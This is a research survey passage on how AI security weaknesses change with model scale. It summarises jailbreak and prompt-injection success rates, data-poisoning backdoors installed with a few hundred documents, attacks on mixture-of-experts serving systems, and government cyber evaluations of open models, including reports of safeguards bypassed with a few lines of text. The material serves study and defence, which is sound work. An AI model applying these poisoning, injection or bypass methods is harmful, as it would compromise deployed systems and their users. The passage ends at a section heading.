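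The jailbreak texts had a similar effect on the odds of success at every size, multiplying them by between 6 and 18 across all twelve models, with 11 for Mixtral and 7 for DeepSeek-V3. The rise in percentage points varied more. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the success rate rose by 59 points and the odds by a factor of about 18, while in the largest it rose by only 11 points and the odds by a factor of about 8. A small model therefore gives a poor estimate of how many points a jailbreak will add in a large one, but a fair estimate of how much it will multiply the odds.

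Prompt injection shows less of a trend with size. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), which concerns notices to pilots, compares seven open models listed at 8 to 120 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded between 53% and 64% of the time against every model, with overlapping margins of error. The models included two sparse ones from the same family, GPT-OSS-20B (57.1%) and GPT-OSS-120B (56.7%). With about 150 attempts per model, the study would miss a modest difference, and it had no matched control. It also ranks the sparse Llama 4 Scout by its 17 billion active parameters but lists the GPT-OSS models by their total parameters.

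*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition that included the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two models have similar scores on a difficult science test. K2 faced fewer types of task because it cannot read images. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates falling from 1.3% to 0.5%. The study concludes that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability, so it is risky to predict the robustness of one company's large model from another's small one.

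### Poisoning with a near-constant number of documents

Data poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. Attackers usually want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anyone can publish text on the web, and developers train on much of it.

Earlier work suggested that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a dense model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models were more susceptible in most of the series tested, though the dense Gemma 2 family showed the opposite. Both studies poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller datasets. For pre-training, researchers had generally assumed that an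 attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained dense models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight setups, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

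The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase above 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across sizes even though this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

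The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share when the team continued training a dense 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to add a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Similarly, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

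The larger the training set, the more it matters whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the data. If an attacker needed 0.0035% of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens, that would take about 320,000 documents of the same length. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about one token in 37 million. A larger training set also draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant documents. But applying the result to K2 means extrapolating from 260 billion tokens, the most Souly and colleagues used, to 15.5 trillion. This 60-fold increase is larger than the whole range they covered.

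The figure of 250 depends on the behaviour being installed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on the dense Qwen3-4B with a backdoor meant to make the model misuse its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In both studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the backdoor in *SilentCall* needed several times as many. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that a result about gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier MoE model.

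Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives later safety training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it can. They trained dense models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived clean post-training and worked more often in the larger models. They used the same amount of data and the same share of poison for all three sizes, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size better than one in which size and data grow together.

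The effect of some kinds of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the count. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how far corrupted text reduces a model's general ability to predict clean text. In its experiments on models built like the dense OLMo family, the damage grew as a power of the poisoned share, and larger models were more sensitive. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs to poison a substantial share of the data.

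### What sparsity could change

The 250-document result may reflect two effects that roughly cancel. More clean data could dilute the poison, while a larger model learns more from each example. In the main series of Souly and colleagues, data and parameters grew together, at 20 tokens per parameter. In a sparse model, this ratio depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. K2 trained on about 15 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the study's ratio, but on about 475 per active parameter, which is far above it. Whether K2 resembles the models in the study therefore depends on which parameter count determines how quickly a model learns a backdoor.

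No study described here varied sparsity while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, so the following argument is based on reasoning rather than an experimental result.

If the router spread poisoned tokens evenly, each of *E* experts would receive *k*/*E* of them. Each expert would receive one quarter of the 420,000 tokens in Mixtral, or about 105,000, and 1/56 in K3, or 7,500, which is the length of four or five poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to backdoor a dense model. If each expert had to learn the backdoor separately, an attacker would need about 14,000 documents to give every expert in K3 the full 420,000 tokens.

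But K3's attention layers and shared experts process every poisoned token. About 55 billion of its 104 billion active parameters lie outside the routed experts, more than four times the total in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Those parameters might be enough to store a simple backdoor without the routed experts.

Spreading tokens evenly across experts might also dilute the poison less than the token count suggests. A poisoned document has about 1,680 tokens on average, so an expert in K3 would receive about 30 tokens from each one and would still receive some of the poison from nearly all 250 documents. Souly and colleagues suspect that poisoning a model takes a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and even routing would hardly change how many of those steps each expert gets.

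Routing the poisoned tokens to the same few experts would undo the dilution. Routers seem to choose experts largely by topic, so poisoned documents about one subject might go mostly to the same experts. If every poisoned token went to the same sixteen experts in a K3 layer, each of them would process all 420,000, as a dense layer would. The poisoned share of those experts' training data would then be 56 times the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Load balancing would not prevent this, because it evens out the total number of tokens each expert receives, and a few hundred documents are too few to affect those totals much. Random gibberish might spread across more experts than text on a single subject.

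In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately confined a backdoor to a few experts in tests on three MoE models with up to about 16 billion total parameters. They controlled the training itself, so the result does not show whether poisoned documents alone would confine a backdoor in this way.

If a backdoor depended on a few experts, that concentration could also help a defender, because disabling those experts might remove the backdoor, as it does some refusals. A backdoor in attention or the shared experts would be harder to remove this way.

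## Tests of serving systems: weaknesses that come from sharing and distributing experts

Some weaknesses exist only because a company shares one large model among many users and spreads its experts over many machines. A small model may lack them, and so may a large model that another company serves differently. Jailbreaks, by contrast, work the same way however many processors a model runs on.

### What a large deployment adds

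A provider of a trillion-parameter model puts tokens from many users into each batch, because fetching an expert's weights from memory takes about as long whether one token uses them or fifty do. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding.

Under expert parallelism, tokens travel to their experts and back at every MoE layer. Nvidia, in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), calls the outward trip dispatch and the return trip combine. For each token, dispatch sends about *k* × *h* × (*g* − 1)/*g* numbers to other devices, where *k* is the number of experts the token is sent to, *h* is the length of the token's list of numbers and *g* is the number of devices. Combine sends as many back. With only one device, this traffic is zero. For Kimi K3 on 64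 devices, it comes to about 10 million numbers per token over all 92 MoE layers, or 21 megabytes at 16-bit precision, unless the software merges duplicates.

Providers can divide the same model across devices in different ways. *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind the widely used open-source serving program SGLang, describes a K2 service that runs on 128 graphics processors and keeps 96 extra copies of experts on the decoding machines. For K3, LMSYS (2026) instead assigns different layers to different devices during prefill and splits up the text during decoding. The quick-start command in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the rival program vLLM, uses eight-way tensor parallelism. Used alone, this method cuts every expert into eight slices, one per device, so all eight devices share the work of a busy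 expert and uneven routing can't overload one of them.

### When one user's tokens displace another's

Some MoE systems limit how many tokens an expert may process from each batch. For a batch of *T* tokens and a layer that chooses *k* of *E* experts, the usual limit is

capacity = *C* × *T* × *k* / *E*

where *C* sets the slack. At *C* = 1, each expert has room for exactly the average load. Once an expert is full, the system sends further tokens to another expert or drops them, which means that they skip the expert and continue to the next layer.

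Hayes, Shumailov and Yona of Google DeepMind showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) that one user can interfere with another when experts have limited capacity and a token's routing depends on the other inputs in the batch. An attacker's tokens can then fill an expert that someone else's tokens need.

The team tested this on Mixtral 8x7B, whose normal code has no capacity limit, so they added one of 38 tokens per expert. The batch contained eight prompts of 12 tokens each. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven and the order of the batch. Before the attack, the model assigned a probability of 25.9% to the right answer and about 20% to the most likely wrong answer. When the attacker's tokens filled one expert, it had no room for a single token of the victim's prompt, and the wrong answer became more likely than the right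 one.

That was a failure of integrity, because the victim received a wrong answer. In a test of availability, each expert could take only 20 tokens, and all six of the victim's tokens that had used a particular expert lost access to it.

This was a toy experiment, and the right answer had only a small lead. The attack failed when the victim's prompt came first in the batch or when *C* was 2 or more. But *C* = 2 would give much less protection in a sparser model. An expert fills up when a share *Ck*/*E* of the batch's tokens choose it. At *C* = 2, that share is half the batch in Mixtral but only 3.6% with K3's 16 of 896 experts. To rule out overflow, *C* has to equal the sparsity, which is 4 for Mixtral and 56 for K3.

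In a later Google DeepMind experiment on privacy, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full. The experiment used expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, up to its capacity. Whether an expert accepts one user's token therefore depends on other users' tokens, and the outcome can reveal something about those users' text.

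The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its router with an expert-choice one, and rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. They also assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model, could arrange the batch, and could repeatedly have the victim's text processed alongside the attacker's own inputs. Every guess came from a set of 27 characters.

The method would be infeasible on a full-size model without major changes, because the attacker's computation on their own copy includes a factor of 2^(layers × experts per layer). This factor is about 65,000 for two layers of eight experts, but about 10⁷⁷ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. A better method might avoid this growth. The experiment shows that a leak can exist, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could exploit it in practice.

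Current serving systems have largely removed the conditions for both attacks. In top-k routing without capacity limits, a token's own scores determine its experts, and each chosen expert processes the token no matter how busy it is. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, K3's balancing biases stop changing once training ends, which leaves an ordinary top-k router. The load balancers in LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) also don't change the router's choices or drop tokens.

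The conditions could return, because Nvidia's training software still offers capacity limits as an option. Batch size can also change how a processor rounds its sums, which might occasionally change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, but an attacker would find that much harder to control.

### Slow answers instead of wrong ones

Without a capacity limit, an expert has to process every token routed to it, and the rest of the batch has to wait.

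Suppose *g* devices share the expert work of one step equally and each takes a time *t*. If all of that work instead falls on one device, the step takes up to *g* × *t*, while the other devices are idle. With only one device, *g* is 1, so this slowdown can't happen.

*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit. If *E* experts are split evenly across *g* devices, a token can send at most *E*/*g* of its *k* choices to the same device, and never more than *k*. The average is *k*/*g*, so the busiest device can receive at most *g* times its fair share or *E*/*k* times (the sparsity), whichever is smaller. For Mixtral, the limit is 2 on two devices and 4 on four or more. It is 16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 devices and 56 for K3 on 64, so no experiment on Mixtral could show the worst case for K3.

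Huang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to about 120 billion parameters, using hostile inputs that make the router send most tokens to the same few experts. They measured the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for the answer to begin. The table shows the time for batches made up entirely of these inputs, as a multiple of the time for ordinary requests. Gaps mark combinations that the model or the serving software did not allow.

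| Model | Sparsity | 2 devices | 8 devices | 16 devices | 32 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 1.23 | 2.48 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 10.7 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.97 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 2.15 |
| Kimi Linear | 32 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 1.04 | 1.22 | – | – |

Every model slowed down more when it ran on more devices. Ordinary users also waited longer if their requests shared a batch with hostile ones. When half the batch was hostile, the wait was 1.61 times as long for Mixtral on eight devices and 1.53 times as long for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32. On eight devices, the share of requests that missed a target response time rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%, depending on the model.

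These slowdowns are far below the theoretical limits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 devices, the expert computation took 3.22 times as long, compared with a limit of 16 times. The time to first token rose less because attention and other work did not slow down. Ordinary traffic is also somewhat uneven, so the baseline for the comparison is not perfectly balanced.

A small deployment may show no delay even when the routing is badly skewed. Suppose all tokens choose the same two of Mixtral's eight experts, and each of two devices holds four. If the two experts are on different devices, each device does half the work, as it would with balanced routing. If the pair were random in each layer, the two experts would share a device in only 3 of 7 layers on average, and the expert step would take twice as long in those layers. Averaged over all layers, the step would take 1.43 times as long as usual. Huang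 and colleagues measured 1.52 times.

The same reasoning gives a very different result for K3 on 64 devices with 14 experts each. If the router sent every token to the same sixteen experts, each on a different device, those sixteen devices would each have four times the average load and the other 48 would be idle. With random placement, at least two of the sixteen experts would usually share a device, which would then have at least eight times the average load. These figures also assume ordinary expert parallelism with no copies of experts, and nobody has published such a measurement for K3.

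Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter model that K3 was developed from, is probably the tested model most similar to K3. Its 63% slowdown on 32 devices makes the concern plausible for K3, but K3 has more than three times as many experts per layer, and its providers can use newer serving software.

Huang and colleagues also sent hostile and normal prompts to commercial services, at a low rate to avoid disrupting them. The hostile prompts took 1.5 to 4.7 times as long as the normal ones, using the lower end of each confidence interval. These figures are harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot see how a service places its experts or what else it does with unusual prompts. The 4.7 was for Kimi Linear, and is well above anything the team measured in its own tests of that model, so uneven routing may not be the only cause.

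### Moving and copying experts

A provider can move busy experts to different devices. Huang and colleagues simulated a placement that separates the experts most likely to receive hostile inputs. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 devices, this reduced their measure of concentration by 36.7%. The placement did not help when the number of devices was large or the model used very few experts per token. Llama 4 Scout uses only one, so if all tokens are sent to the same expert, the device holding that expert gets all the work, wherever the expert is placed.

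Copying an expert works better because its tokens can then go to several devices. All copies have the same weights, so the answer doesn't depend on which copy a token uses. The difficulty is knowing which experts to copy. A common method, DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer, uses records of past traffic and may rearrange the experts only every ten minutes or so, and the traffic can change in that time.

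In *UltraEP*, Wei, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of periodic rebalancing can make the imbalance worse. Their system plans new copies for every layer and every small batch, using the router's actual choices. In tests on up to 256 processors, with models of 106 to 671 billion parameters, it reduced the busiest device's load from 1.30–4.01 times the average to 1.01–1.04 times. They focused on prefill because decoding spends so much time fetching weights from memory that uneven computation matters much less.

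Uneven loads are normal even without an attacker. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* argues that they may be desirable, because they let a model concentrate knowledge of a subject in a few experts. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ISER-MoE*, measured the unevenness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. For the same mixture of ordinary requests, adding devices raised the busiest device's load from 1.20 times the average with 4 devices to 1.44 times with 8, 1.84 times with 16 and 2.24 times with 24.

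This is unusually direct evidence at more than a trillion parameters, and it agrees with the trend in the smaller models. Peng and colleagues then tested a system that copies busy experts through the switch connecting the devices. On eight devices, it raised prefill throughput by 17.4% on maths problems and 7.2% on AI agents' long prompts.

SGLang's two balancers bring smaller gains. One sends the shared expert's work to less busy devices and raised total throughput by 1.5% to 4.9%. The other divides tokens among existing copies of an expert and gained 0.8% to 7.3%, but it slowed the system slightly when there were no copies to choose from. LMSYS measured these gains on ordinary test questions, so they don't show how well either method would withstand a deliberate overload.

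Copies also protect against device failures. When a device fails, its experts become unavailable, and in SGLang's older MoE mode this could stop a whole group of devices. If each device had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, a rate invented for illustration, a group of 64 would have a failure on about 6% of days. LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) describes a newer mode that detects the failure and sends tokens to surviving copies.

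### How MoonEP changes the problem

Moonshot AI released its own solution, MoonEP, alongside K3's weights. The software has been public since 29 July 2026, according to Open Source For You (2026). After the router has chosen the experts for a batch, MoonEP selects which ones to copy, sends the copies to spare slots on less busy devices and divides the tokens among them. If each device contributes *S* tokens and the model chooses *k* experts per token, every device processes exactly *S* × *k* token assignments, however uneven the routing is.

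In the extreme K3 example above, each of the sixteen busy experts has enough work for four devices. If these experts start on different devices, MoonEP can make three copies of each and put one copy on each of the 48 idle devices, so that all 64 do the same amount of work. codepointer reports that Moonshot proved a balanced plan always exists with at most *E*/*g* extra experts per device, which is 14 for K3 on 64 devices.

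For serving, *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends only three or four spare slots per device. A device that needs more experts than that reads the remaining weights directly from the devices that hold them. This is slightly slower but does not affect the answer.

MoonEP therefore removes the overload that the attack by Huang and colleagues depends on, at least as measured in tokens. But the planning and copying it adds also take time. Peng and colleagues calculate that one expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro occupies 37 megabytes and takes about 41 microseconds to send over a fast link. They also simulated a planner that sends every copy directly from the expert's home device. In the most demanding 1% of cases on 24 devices, the busiest device had to send ten copies for a single layer. A hostile batch might still cause some delay by forcing many copies at once, though probably much less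 than if one device had to do all the computation.

The published benchmarks do not show how much delay would remain at full size. Chen and colleagues ran them on eight devices, far fewer than the 64 that Moonshot recommends for K3, and did not use hostile prompts. As the routing became more uneven, training time stayed flat with MoonEP but rose steadily with DeepSeek's older communication library until the devices ran out of memory. Anyone who downloads K3 can serve it without MoonEP, so a security test of Moonshot's own service may not apply to another provider's.

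*Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* removes the imbalance by changing the model itself. It divides each token's list of numbers into groups, each with its own router and experts, and puts all of a group's experts on one device. Every token goes through every group, so each device receives the same amount of work whichever experts the routers select. Meituan trained a 69-billion-parameter model with four such groups. If a group's experts are spread over several devices, the load can still become uneven within the group, and Meituan then uses MoonEP.

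### What a test on a small copy can miss

| Weakness | What it needs from the model | What it needs from the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers through displaced tokens | Several experts to choose from; greater sparsity makes a given *C* less safe | Capacity limits, shared batches, routing that depends on batch order |
| Leaks of another user's text | Expert-choice routing | Shared batches that the attacker can arrange |
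| Delays from uneven routing | A router that sends unusual inputs to a few experts | Experts on several devices, without enough copying |
| Outages after one device fails | Nothing in particular | Experts on several devices, without spare copies |

The tendency to send unusual inputs to a few experts is a property of the model, so researchers can record it on a single processor. Huang and colleagues found similar patterns in Mixtral and its fine-tuned variants, which suggests that the tendency arises in pre-training. The resulting delay cannot appear on a single processor, because the work cannot be divided unevenly when one device does all of it. A test with only one user's tokens also cannot reveal an effect on other users.

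The number of devices in a test matters more than the size of the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is about a hundredth of K3's size, but the problem was clear once its experts were spread across 32 devices. A provider that tested the model on eight devices would have measured a 22% delay, which would have risen to 115% with the same weights on 32 devices.

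## Evaluations of released trillion-parameter models

Once a developer releases a trillion-parameter model, evaluators can test it directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested several of the largest open models, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their results are good evidence of the models' capabilities but much weaker evidence about whether size explains them.

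### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released its weights, and CAISI (2026) published the results. The first of their two main tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

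The second test is an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

The table compares K3 with leading US models and with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The institutes considered GLM-5.2 the open model most capable of cyberattacks as of June 2026. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

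| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited for arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work. The institutes had switched off the US models' filters, so the table compares what the models can do. The public can get less from the US models because those filters are normally on.

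The lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is probably real but modest. The two models' scores differed by 8 points, while two measurements of GLM-5.2 differed by 3. The earlier measurement, 21.4%, appeared in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) the same month.

Later steps in the network attack take longer and require more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so reaching step 17 does not mean that K3 did half the work. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which proves that it can, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a path to the end.

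An average step count also can't show why a model stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation for K3, attributing its gap with the best closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. K3 did solve some of Irregular's long scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

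### Earlier open models

CAISI had already tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before answering, in November 2025. The table shows some of CAISI's published scores for it and earlier open models, as percentages of tasks solved. CVE-Bench and Cybench test hacking, and SWE-Bench Verified tests fixing bugs in real software.

| Model | Total parameters | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified |
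|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | About 120 billion at most | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 671 billion | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.04 trillion | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |

The three DeepSeek models are the same size, yet the Cybench score more than doubled from the first to the last. K2 Thinking is over 50% larger than V3.1 and had the same Cybench score, though it did clearly better on CVE-Bench. gpt-oss is much smaller than the other four models and had the highest Cybench score.

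The 2026 models show a similar mismatch between size and capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and no Chinese open model was larger when GLM-5.2 came out, but AISI found GLM-5.2 better on 70 short hacking tasks and in the network attack. AISI estimated that the two models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, whereas open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

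K2 Thinking's and K3's published scores have no benchmark in common, so they can't be compared directly. CAISI avoids this problem by placing all models on one scale. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published charts, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten times the odds of success, so if one model has a 10% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 53% chance.

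This method describes each model's ability with a single number. K3's number has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. If K3 is worse at writing browser exploits than at other kinds of hacking, its number will be too low.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyber data

K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more post-training. Moonshot AI found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with more post-training. The company traced this to security material in the general mid-training data (mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

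Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model must run arbitrary code by exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

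All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or some multiple of that. If it had 21, the removal lowered the score from 19 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise from K3's 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

Despite the small number of tasks, this is a rare controlled comparison at full size. It suggests that removing obvious security data reduces the ability only slightly, perhaps because a model that is good at general programming can work out much of what is missing.

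Outside tests also show that the released model is still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier one. On the first, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank two models with such close results, but they show that K3.1 Pro can complete an attack on a network with working antivirus software.

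K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, but disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5.

GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for exploits without stating a malicious purpose. But when CAISI gave it thirty requests with a clearly malicious purpose, it refused most of them, even with published jailbreaks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed.

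A single refusal rate doesn't describe a model's safeguards, because the rate also depends on the requests used in the test. If one evaluator tests a small model with openly malicious requests and another tests a large model with technical tasks, the large model will seem far less safe even if both would behave identically on the same test.

### Why a change between releases is not an effect of size

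K3 differs from K2 in architecture, training recipe and data as well as size. According to NVIDIA's model page, the size and sources of K3's training data are undisclosed, so outsiders can't correct for the difference in data when they measure the gain from K2 to K3.

The Decoder suggests one way K3's training data could have shaped its results. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, such outputs would contain plenty of general programming but little about exploits. K3 would then do well on ordinary benchmarks and poorly on ExploitBench, as it did. The accusation may be false, and other explanations would fit the scores equally well. But if this explanation is right, a model of any size trained on the same outputs could have the same gap.

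K3.1 Pro provides firmer evidence that K3's low exploit scores did not reflect a limit on models of its size. Both are sparse models with 2.8 trillion parameters, but within three months of K3's result, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks, even after Moonshot had removed the security data.

This comparison rules out size as the cause of the improvement, but it doesn't show how much size contributed to the final result. Post-training might work better on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters than on one with 30 billion. To find out, Moonshot would have to give a small model the same post-training and compare the gains. A model can reach this level without K3's size, since V4.1-Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on the same test and is almost certainly smaller. No open model larger than K3.1 Pro is known.

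Evaluations of single models are more useful for checking whether a mechanism exists at full size. For example, GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro both have safeguards that refuse openly malicious requests but allow technical work towards the same end, so this weakness is not limited to smaller or older models. These results don't show whether it is more or less common in the largest models.

### The same weakness can do more harm in a more capable model

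For an attempt at misuse to succeed, the safeguards have to fail and the model then has to complete the task. The chance of success is

P(safeguards fail) × P(model completes the task once they have failed).

A jailbreak study usually measures the first factor, and the network exercise measures the second. The second can differ between models even when the first does not, as with GLM-5.2 and K3. Neither model's safeguards stopped it from developing exploits, so the first factor was about 1 for both. But K3 got six steps further through the network than GLM-5.2 on average and once reached the end, so an attacker could do more with it.

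The two factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose one model's safeguards always fail and it completes 10% of attacks, while another's fail only 20% of the time and it completes 60% of attacks when they do (the second set of numbers is invented). An attempt would succeed 10% of the time with the first model and 12% with the second, despite the second model's much better safeguards. The second model would seem five times as safe if we compared only refusals, and six times as dangerous if we compared only ability.

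Repeated attempts increase the risk further. At K3's measured rate of one success in ten, 22 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of at least one success, so the price of each attempt also matters. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. If failed attempts have no consequences, a cheap model that usually fails can be more useful to an attacker than an expensive one that usually succeeds. Against a real company, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

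Attack success rates also don't measure how much damage an answer could do. A typical jailbreak test counts both a program that crashes a browser and one that takes control of the computer as harmful answers. On ExploitBench, K3 reached some of the earlier milestones but never arbitrary code execution, which the leading US models achieved for about half the flaws. A jailbreak with the same success rate on all of these models could therefore enable more damage with the US models.

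Open release makes any given weakness more harmful, because a developer can't repair downloaded copies, monitor their use or ban anyone from using them. This applies to both OLMoE and K3, but it matters more for K3 because an attacker can do more with it.

Whether the safeguards of larger or more capable models fail more often has to be measured separately, and the evidence so far is mixed. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were less secure than US ones, and that hidden instructions could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails or running malware. GLM-5.2, a later and more capable model, withstood every published attack of this kind that CAISI tried, although US models held out longer against attacks that an automated system adapted to each model.

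In the public prompt-injection competition described earlier, participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks effective against the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was not true. An attack developed on a weakly defended small model may therefore fail against a well-defended large one, even if the large model could do far more damage once hijacked.

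## How to test whether a failure depends on scale

Released models differ in many ways besides size, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of size has to vary it while keeping as much else as possible the same. Most ways to do this take far less compute than training a second Kimi K3.

### Predicting a model left out of the fit

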